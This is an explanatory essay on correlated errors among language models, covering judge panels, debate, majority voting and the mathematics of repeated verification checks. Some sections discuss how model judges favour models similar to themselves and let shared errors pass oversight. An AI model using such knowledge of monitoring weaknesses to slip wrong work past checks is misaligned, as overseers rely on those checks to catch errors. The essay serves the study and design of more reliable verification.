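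In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program written at two universities from the same specification. According to Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, each version went through a million automated tests. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the individual versions were very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen. Supporters of multiversion programming disputed this, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply.

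Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, two programs both fail on 0.01% of them. But if all the failures fall on a difficult 2% of inputs, where each program fails half the time, both fail on 0.5%, which is 50 times as often.

The other drawback was that writing N versions takes about N times as much work as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions easy to produce and that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. Whether those versions fail independently depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

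### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

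When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 7 percentage points on the second leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation better than average. The most extreme pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

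Shared mistakes also distort the verdicts of a model that judges other models, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% compared with 41%).

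To test whether this was a general pattern, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that accuracy does not inflate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right. Their measure subtracts this expected agreement and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. So more capable models make fewer errors, but another model may be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

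### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the value of a panel of different models by giving the same questions to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The test used 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

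For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples turns this into an effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

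effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an average of k votes. With nine judges it is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13, so they are worth 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would help very little, because the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes, as k grows.

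Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if each judge had kept its own pattern of errors but erred independently of the others. The table compares this prediction with the actual results. MNLI and SNLI are the sentence tasks. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the better of two explanations for a short story, and in RewardBench, a later check, they choose the better of two chatbot answers.

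| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap without becoming unstable.

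Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because picking that judge requires already knowing the right answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so a user who had chosen one at random would have gained about 4.5 points on average by switching to the panel, which is a small improvement for nine times the work.

For comparison, Kohli estimates that simulated panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same three datasets. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred that people had given. This method accounts for difficult items but not for groups of people who share habits or training, so a real panel of ten colleagues might be less independent.

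### How well the result holds up

Disputed labels probably account for some of the correlated error that Kohli reports. If 50 people say that one sentence follows from another and 45 say it doesn't quite, a model that sides with the 45 counts as wrong. When several models do so, Kohli records a correlated error, although they may only share a reading of an ambiguous sentence. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers that don't depend on a vote, they were worth 1.99.

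Changing the instructions didn't help either. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell by about three points.

A team at Amazon had better results with a similar panel. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each, or 21 configurations, to check facts about 12,726 products. For a laptop stand with "Silver Finish" in its title, the color silver is correct, black is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. Yet the majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single configuration did better.

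That accuracy is partly circular. The program that generated each product also labeled it, and if the panel agreed with the label, the team accepted it without review. A judge that disagreed with both was therefore counted as wrong. Experts reviewed the 1,416 cases in which the panel contradicted the label. They sided with the panel in 786 (56%) and with the original label in 470 (33%), and found both wrong in the rest. An expert also checked 400 of the accepted cases and overturned 12, none of them among the 100 in which all 21 configurations had agreed.

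The panel was useful even though its votes were far from independent, because the equivalent of two and a half independent votes is still better than one, especially when no member is much better than the others. Using different models also helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

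### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. By Kish's formula, the 15 models were equivalent to about 2.0 independent votes on the easier questions and 2.4 on the harder ones, similar to Kohli's nine models.

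Chen then gave 330 competition math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Neither a vote among these models nor a system that picks the best model for each question could have produced the right answer to those 17. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and any mistakes in the answer key would look exactly like errors that every model shares.

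The clearest evidence on whether better models are also more independent comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving one another hints about cards that the holders cannot see. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) gave each player one of two secret conventions. Under one, a color hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep it". The other reverses these meanings. Language models read the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player followed. The table covers only players who had received at least one hint, since the others had not yet shown how they react to one.

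| Three observers | Average error rate | All three wrong | If errors were independent | Equivalent independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, three copies | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three copies | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three copies | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three copies | 13% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, three copies | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
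| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column, which uses a different definition from Kish's, gives the number of independent observers with the model's error rate who would all be wrong as often as the model's copies are. From the weakest model to the strongest, the error rate falls by almost two thirds, but the chance that all three copies are wrong falls by less than half. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the three other copies that Beaumaster and Schrater sampled all did the same 41% of the time. For Opus 5.5, it was 78%. With more effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but it was no more accurate and its copies were no more independent.

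Mixing models made it less common for every member of a team to be wrong together, even though teams of different Claude models were less accurate on average than three copies of Opus 5.5. The experiment is limited because every observer read the same transcript, and a misleading transcript can fool any reader.

People's errors are also correlated, though less strongly than models' errors, so a human panel doesn't guarantee independence either. In data on forecasters and on people judging emotions in video clips, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For people labeling small images, the figure was 39 times.

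### Why models err together

Models may make the same mistake for several reasons. Some questions are hard for everyone. Models may also learn the same misconceptions from overlapping training data, or pick up each other's errors through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Similar fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds, might also give different models the same habits. The cause hardly matters to someone counting the models' votes today, but it determines what would reduce the shared errors. For example, using different training data can remove a shared misconception but won't make a smudged invoice readable.

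Much of the overlap in models' errors comes from some questions being harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and that accounting for question difficulty removes much of the apparent correlation. In the Hanabi study, a statistical model based only on how hard each player was to read and how accurate each language model was predicted joint errors at 4 to 11 times the independent rate. Opus 5.5's actual joint errors were 1.66 times that prediction, while the two weakest language models had no such excess.

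Kohli seems to contradict this, since difficulty accounted for only 7% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. The two studies probably differ because they measure difficulty differently, and neither method can cleanly separate the two causes. Kohli used disagreement among people, which misses questions that people find easy and models find hard. An estimate from the models' own errors can't distinguish a misconception that all the models share from a hard question.

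Models that miss a question often choose the same wrong answer. If the question were merely hard, they would presumably guess, and their wrong answers would scatter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample had missed. Each question had nine wrong options, but on some questions every model chose the same one. This points to shared misconceptions or tempting wrong options, although a tempting option might mislead people too.

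Models from the same company tend to make only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found no detectable difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Running the same model again is still clearly worse than using another model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found a median correlation of 1.00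 between repeated runs of one model, after adjusting for how often it erred, and almost no gain from a majority vote of three.

Even when pairing models from different families makes their errors less correlated, the benefit can be small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two open-weight models both accept the same false claim. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the share also depends on how often each model errs. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4%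 even when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Replacing one of the models with one whose errors are less correlated but more frequent could easily cancel the gain.

None of these studies isolates the effect of distillation or overlapping training data. Doing so would require training otherwise identical models with and without the shared material. However, research on how models handle their own errors provides direct evidence that gaps in fine-tuning data can give different models the same weakness.

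### Missing one's own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partial reply, which the model then had to continue. Models often corrected a user who stated that 1 + 1 is 3 but let the identical statement stand in their own reply. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of about that size.

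The models had the knowledge to correct these errors. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data, which very rarely includes examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Further training on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced it by 89%. The data used to train reasoning models contains far more corrections, so the problem is probably smaller in the newest models, but Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, still had a blind spot of 41%.

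This suggests showing an agent's work to a fresh copy of the same model as if someone else had written it, which is easy to do, but the benefit was much smaller for errors that models make on their own. When Tsui presented models with their own natural mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models can usually detect planted errors, but a natural error often comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, which a copy shares. A fresh copy is therefore worth trying as a reviewer, but it is a poor substitute for a different model.

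### What conversation adds

The agents discussed so far worked alone. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents communicate. They combined four small open models with five prompt styles to make 20 agents. Agents from this pool answered questions from five benchmarks, first alone and then under four arrangements, including a chain in which each agent saw all the earlier answers and a debate with one round of revision.

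For pairs of isolated agents that differed in both model and prompt, the correlation between which questions each agent got right and wrong averaged 0.35. The table shows how much each feature added in a statistical model of 4,325 pairs.

| Feature | Added correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.18 |
| Debate | 0.12 |
| Same underlying model | 0.10 |
| Tree, in which about half of the agents see two others' answers and the rest see none | 0.07 |
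| Hub, in which only one agent sees the others' answers | 0.01 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.01 |

Talking in a chain increased the correlation between agents' errors more than sharing a model did. Their errors became more alike as they saw more of each other's answers. Giving agents different roles, a common way to make a team look diverse, had almost no effect.

Conversation also corrected mistakes. On grade-school math, debate turned 55% of wrong answers into right ones and only 6% of right answers into wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, 11% of wrong answers became right and 26% of right answers became wrong. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because the agents had started with far more wrong answers than right. The accuracy of the final vote changed little between arrangements, but the reliability of a large majority as a sign of a right answer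 did change. After a chain discussion of TruthfulQA questions, the share of agents supporting an answer overstated how likely it was to be right.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared debate with a simple vote more directly. Three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, read the same search results and decided how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. After a debate, the same three models were right only about 76% of the time, worse than any of them alone. Kota attributes this to confident models with wrong answers persuading models that had been right. Even before any debate, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, perhaps partly because all three relied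 on the same evidence.

Human forecasters provide a parallel. Beaumaster and Schrater found that forecasters who had the same training shared no more errors than others did. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so this result is only suggestive.

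The evidence on debate is mixed. Debate seems to help when a good argument is easy to recognize, as in arithmetic, and to hurt when a confident mistake sounds as convincing as the truth. The models in both direct comparisons were small or fairly old. In Google's larger comparison, described earlier, debate did about as well as a single agent but was not tested against a real vote. A cautious design would keep a record of each agent's answer from before any discussion. If nine agents agree after talking but were split five to four beforehand, their agreement adds little evidence to the original vote.

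### What would settle the question for current models

Average correlation between pairs of models is the most common measure, but it cannot show how often all the models in a panel are wrong together. Chen proves this in general, and an example with three models and four questions shows why. Suppose A and B miss the first question, A and C the second, B and C the third, and none of them the fourth. Now suppose A alone misses the first, B alone the second, C alone the third, and all three the fourth. In both cases each model misses two questions and each pair shares one miss, so all the correlations are the same. But all three models are wrong together on none of the questions in the first case and on a quarter of them in the second. On Chen's math problems, even a detailed statistical model of all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the language models would fail together on 2.3%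 of problems, less than half the actual rate.

A useful test would therefore record every model's answer to every question and report how often all of them are wrong, and how often a majority gives the same wrong answer. It would use current models on the work they are meant to do, with answers that someone can establish without asking another model. The agents would answer alone first, then again after talking to each other. Each model would also answer several times, to separate random slips from errors it makes every time. Real panels of people would answer the same questions, replacing Kohli's simulated panels.

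Such a test needs more questions than most of these studies used. If all the models fail together on about 5% of questions, measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 questions. Open-ended questions would be more informative than multiple-choice ones, where a lucky guess can hide a shared failure. When Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed together on 12.7% of them.

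Companies that already use a panel of models can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. This method gives only a minimum count, because it misses cases where both models consistently reject the true statement and accept the false one. To find those errors, someone has to check a random sample of unanimous answers. The 100 unanimous cases in the Amazon audit contained no errors, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

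## What shared mistakes do to votes and repeated checks

Kohli's nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. How often a majority will be wrong and how many wrong answers will pass several checks in a row depend both on this effective number of judges and on how their errors overlap. All the judges may get the same few items wrong, or many items may be slightly harder for all of them.

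### Votes with a common error

Suppose eleven agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong with probability p = 0.05. On a share ρ of the invoices, something affects all the agents equally, such as a smudged scan. They then all give the same verdict, which is wrong with probability p. On the other invoices, their errors are independent. If F is the failure rate of a majority with independent errors, then

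failure rate = (1 − ρ) × F + ρ × p

Here ρ is also the correlation between two agents' errors. The probability that both agents are wrong is (1 − ρ)p² + ρp, which is ρp(1 − p) more than the p² expected if their errors were independent. Dividing this excess by p(1 − p), the variance of one agent's error, gives the correlation ρ.

The majority fails when at least six of the eleven agents are wrong. Six agents can be chosen in 462 ways, so if errors are independent, exactly six are wrong with probability 462 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁵, or 5.6 in a million. Adding the cases with seven or more brings the failure rate F to 5.8 in a million. With ρ = 0.1, F is 0.9 × 0.0000058 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 5 in a thousand, about 860 times as high.

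Nearly all of these failures come from the term ρ × p, which does not depend on the number of agents. One agent alone would fail on 50 invoices in a thousand, three voting together on 11.5, five on 6.0, and eleven on 5.0. A thousand agents would also fail on 5.0. Voting is still useful, but the first few agents provide most of the benefit.

### A claim that voting tolerates a correlation of 0.99

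Patel and colleagues use the same formula in their January 2026 paper, *The Six Sigma Agent*. They conclude that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, can meet a target of 3.4 failures per million actions even if their errors have a correlation of about 0.99. But at that correlation, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.0000058 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%. That is hardly better than one agent and more than 14,000 times the target.

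The mistake is in the algebra. To find the highest tolerable correlation, one sets the failure rate equal to the target T and solves for ρ:

ρ = (T − F) / (p − F)

Patel and colleagues' expression has p − T in the numerator where it should have T − F, so it equals 1 − ρ. For eleven agents, the correct expression is negative because F, at 5.8 per million, exceeds the target of 3.4 per million. The vote therefore misses the target even if all errors are independent. Their expression gives slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

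Thirteen agents with independent errors fail about once in a million actions, which meets the target. However, they still meet it only if the correlation between their errors is at most 0.0000024/0.05, or about 0.00005, which means they can share an error state on no more than one action in about 21,000.

Patel and colleagues put the correlation between models from different families at about 0.08. At that correlation, thirteen agents would fail on about 4,000 actions per million, compared with the 50,000 failures they give for one small model and the 10,000 they give for GPT-4o. This would still be a large improvement on the small model, but 12-fold rather than 14,700-fold.

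The reported rate of 3.4 per million also appears to have been calculated rather than measured. The failure rates in the paper's appendix come from the formula for independent votes, although for thirteen agents that formula gives 1.0 per million, not 3.4. At the reported rate, observing ten errors would take about three million graded actions.

Patel and colleagues also report contested votes on about 11% of actions, which fits poorly with rare, independent errors. If five agents each erred independently on 5% of actions, two or more would be wrong on only 2.3%. Ambiguous tasks and the software that groups answers by meaning could each explain some of the difference.

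### Why the correlation is not enough

Patel and colleagues present their formula as an upper limit on failures for any given correlation, but majorities can fail more often when voters share errors in other ways. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) examines a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π², so a correlation of 0.1 means that voters copy the leader about 32% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is wrong with probability 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.05, or about 35%, and a majority of eleven is wrong about 15% of the time. Since the leader is wrong on 5% of questions, the majority fails on about 7.5 in a thousand.

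*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, uses another statistical model, in which questions vary in difficulty. The voters' chance of error on each question is drawn from a beta distribution, the same family that Beta reputation scores use. The table applies all of these models to voters who are each wrong 5% of the time.

| How voters share errors | Correlation | Failures per 1,000, eleven voters | Failures per 1,000, unlimited voters |
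|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Questions vary in difficulty (beta) | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Common error state | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Opinion leader | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0 |

With eleven voters, the majority's error rates in the three correlated cases differ by at most a factor of two, and all are hundreds of times higher than with independent voters. With unlimited voters, the result depends on how the errors are correlated. Aksu proves that a majority vote among very many voters fails on exactly those questions where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A wrong opinion leader raises each voter's chance of error only to 35%, so enough voters will outvote the leader's followers. In a common error state, all the voters are wrong together, so adding more does not help.

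Adding voters can reduce accuracy. Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on 70% of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the rest. One agent is right on 75.0% of all questions, a majority of three on 78.6%, and a majority of five on 78.9%. With eleven agents, accuracy falls to 77.4%, and with 25 it is 74.6%, slightly below that of a single agent. Larger groups approach 70%, because they get almost all of the harder questions wrong. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), Yi Liu classifies all such curves of accuracy against group size for questions with two possible answers.

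A small test can show whether voting will help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proposes asking a model a set of questions with known answers, each one twice. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers, a majority of three calls is certain to beat one call on that kind of question. For example, voting will help if 10% of the pairs have one right answer and 4% have none. A mixed pair is a sign of randomness that voting can average out, while two wrong answers suggest a mistake that further calls would repeat. If the sample is small, these percentages need a margin for chance.

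In *Unanimously Bullish*, majority voting among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek corrected almost nothing because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. If their votes had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* tests whether a model of shared errors can predict how groups perform. It estimates error rates and correlations for 28 language models on half of the test items, then predicts the losses of various committees on the other half. The predictions had an R² of 0.967 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.840 when errors were assumed to be independent. The paper also sets the number of approvals required according to how harmful it is to accept a bad item or reject a good one. Compared with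 always using a majority, this reduced losses by about 13% even under the independence assumption. Accounting for correlation brought the total reduction to about 16%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right threshold.

### Why later checks add less

Under the Odds Law, each independent check that accepts an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the same factor. If the checks share errors, the factor shrinks with each check.

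Suppose a verifier reviews 100 wrong payment orders. Each check accepts 10% of the 50 orders with obvious errors and 50% of the 50 with subtle errors, for an average false-accept rate of 30%. After one check, 5 orders with obvious errors and 25 with subtle ones remain. A second check accepts about 13 of these 30, or 43%, and a third accepts about 6 of the 13, or 48%. The rate rises because almost all the remaining orders contain subtle errors, not because the verifier has become worse. If the checks were independent, 9 orders would remain after the second check and fewer than 3 after the third.

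Han turns this into a general theory. Let α be the chance that one check accepts a particular wrong answer. This chance varies from answer to answer. For a given answer, k checks all accept with probability αᵏ. Let mₖ be the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers, known as the k-th moment of α. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

odds after k checks = odds before ÷ mₖ

If α is the same for every wrong answer, mₖ is αᵏ and the formula reduces to the Odds Law. If α varies, then from the second check on, mₖ is larger than the k-th power of the average α, so more errors survive. Han proves that whenever α varies, each check adds less to the log-odds than the one before.

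The main assumption is that the verdicts on a given item are exchangeable, meaning that only the number of acceptances matters, not their order. This is reasonable for repeated calls to one model with fresh randomness. It is only a rough approximation for a panel when one verifier is much stricter than the others or each verifier misses different kinds of errors.

To get exact numbers, Han assumes α follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average false-accept rate is then a/(a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 1/(a + b + 1). In Han's main example, half of the answers are correct at first, and the average false-accept rate and the correlation are both 0.3. So a + b is 1/0.3 − 1, or about 2.33, which makes a 0.7 and b about 1.63.

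Of the errors that have passed j checks, a share (a + j)/(a + b + j) also passes the next one. That share is 0.7/2.33, or 30%, for the first check and 1.7/3.33, or 51%, for the second. Multiplying the first k shares gives mₖ, the share of errors that pass all k checks. Since correct and wrong answers are equally common at the start, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 1/(1 + mₖ).

| Checks | Remaining errors that the latest check accepts | Errors left per 1,000 | Accepted answers that are correct | Prediction for independent checks |
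|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 66 | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 18 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The two predictions are identical after one check, so testing a single check cannot reveal the problem. After five checks, the accepted answers contain about 20 times as many errors as independence predicts, and after ten, about 3,000 times as many. By Han's formula, it takes 37 checks to reach the 99.8% that independence predicts after five. After many checks, doubling their number removes only about two thirds of the remaining errors.

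### Errors that no check catches

A verifier may accept some wrong answers every time, perhaps because it has the same misconception as the agent that wrote them. If such answers make up a share u of all wrong answers, mₖ can never fall below u. Even an unlimited number of checks can multiply the odds by at most 1/u. For example, if half of all answers are correct at first and u is 10%, the odds can rise from 1 to at most 10, so no more than 10/11, or about 90.9%, of the accepted answers will be correct.

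The average false-accept rate and the correlation are not enough to tell whether there is such a ceiling. Both are 0.3 in every row of the next table. The first row is the best case for five checks and the last row is the worst. Both cases follow from the kind of argument Liu uses to bound the accuracy of three votes.

| How often a check accepts each wrong answer | After 5 checks | After 10 checks | Limit |
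|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time for 59% of them, never for the rest | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Beta distribution | 95.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Always for 11% of them, 21% of the time for the rest | 89.7% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Han's 95.3% therefore depends partly on the choice of a beta distribution. The true value could be anywhere from 89.7% to 98.0%, but even 98.0% is below the 99.8% expected under independence.

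Data from real judges suggest that errors that are very hard to catch can be common. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If every judge had accepted each wrong answer independently with that probability, about 15% of the wrong answers would have passed at least six of the eight. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers actually did.

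### When more checks do harm

The calculations so far assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Suppose instead that each check rejects a random 20% of the correct answers, while wrong answers still follow the beta distribution in Han's example. The second check helps because it keeps 80% of the remaining correct answers but only 51% of the remaining errors. The seventh check keeps 80.4% of the remaining errors, and from then on each check removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors. The share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 87.3% after six checks and falls to 85.5% after ten.

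Han also allows some correct answers to be harder to recognize than others. In one example, the verifier's acceptance rates for correct answers follow a beta distribution with parameters c = 8 and d = 4, with an average of 67%. Wrong answers are the same as before. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. If the checks were independent, it would be almost 100% after twenty.

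For beta distributions like these, where the first check helps but long sequences do harm, the turning point is at

(a × d − c × b) / (b − d)

The result here is 4.3, so the best number of checks, rounding up, is five. More generally, Han proves that the effect of a very long sequence of checks depends on the answers that pass almost every time. If the distribution of acceptance rates has more weight near 100% for wrong answers than for correct ones, enough checks will make results worse. A verifier can therefore be better than chance on average and still do harm if a system uses it too many times.

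Generating new answers until one passes does not avoid this problem, despite Han's argument, mentioned earlier, that false rejections then only add time. Han's own formula for the accuracy of answers that pass every check includes the verifier's acceptance rate for correct ones. So does Iyengar's formula for systems that generate many candidates and return one that passed. If checks remove correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, more attempts do not improve the unfavorable mix of answers that pass.

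A similar problem can arise when a system accepts answers by majority vote instead of requiring every verdict to be positive. Suppose 60% of wrong answers get a positive verdict 75% of the time, and the other 40% get one only 5% of the time. The system accepts 47% of wrong answers with one verdict, but about 60% with a majority vote over many verdicts, because it then accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. Suppose also that the verifier always accepts 90% of correct answers and never accepts the rest, so extra verdicts don't change which ones are accepted. If 40% of all candidates are correct, moving from one verdict to many lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 56% to about 50%.

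Iyengar proves that extra verdicts lower this share whenever they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%, but final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change with the same eight judges reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

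### Finding the right number of checks

A system should add a check only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a correct final answer is worth $10 and a check costs one cent. Another check is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than 0.001. With independent checks and an average false-accept rate of 0.3, the best number of checks is six.

With the beta distribution in Han's example, the best number is 15. For large numbers of checks, Han derives the approximation

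best number ≈ (κ × b × value ÷ cost)^(1/(b + 1))

where κ is a constant of about 0.92 in this example. The formula gives 16, close to the exact answer. With independent checks, the best number grows only with the logarithm of value divided by cost. Correlation can therefore justify more checks, because each one leaves more errors for the next to catch. But if the verifier always accepts 11% of wrong answers, as in the last row of the table above, the best number is only five. These calculations leave out false rejections and the price of generating new answers.

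To choose sensibly, an operator needs to measure how the verifier behaves. Han shows that two verdicts per item are enough to estimate the correlation:

1. Collect wrong answers from the agent whose work the verifier will check. Planted errors, or errors from another agent, may be easier to catch.
2. Run the verifier twice on each one, with fresh randomness.
3. Let m₁ be the share of verdicts that are positive, and m₂ the share of answers that get two positive verdicts. The correlation is (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)).

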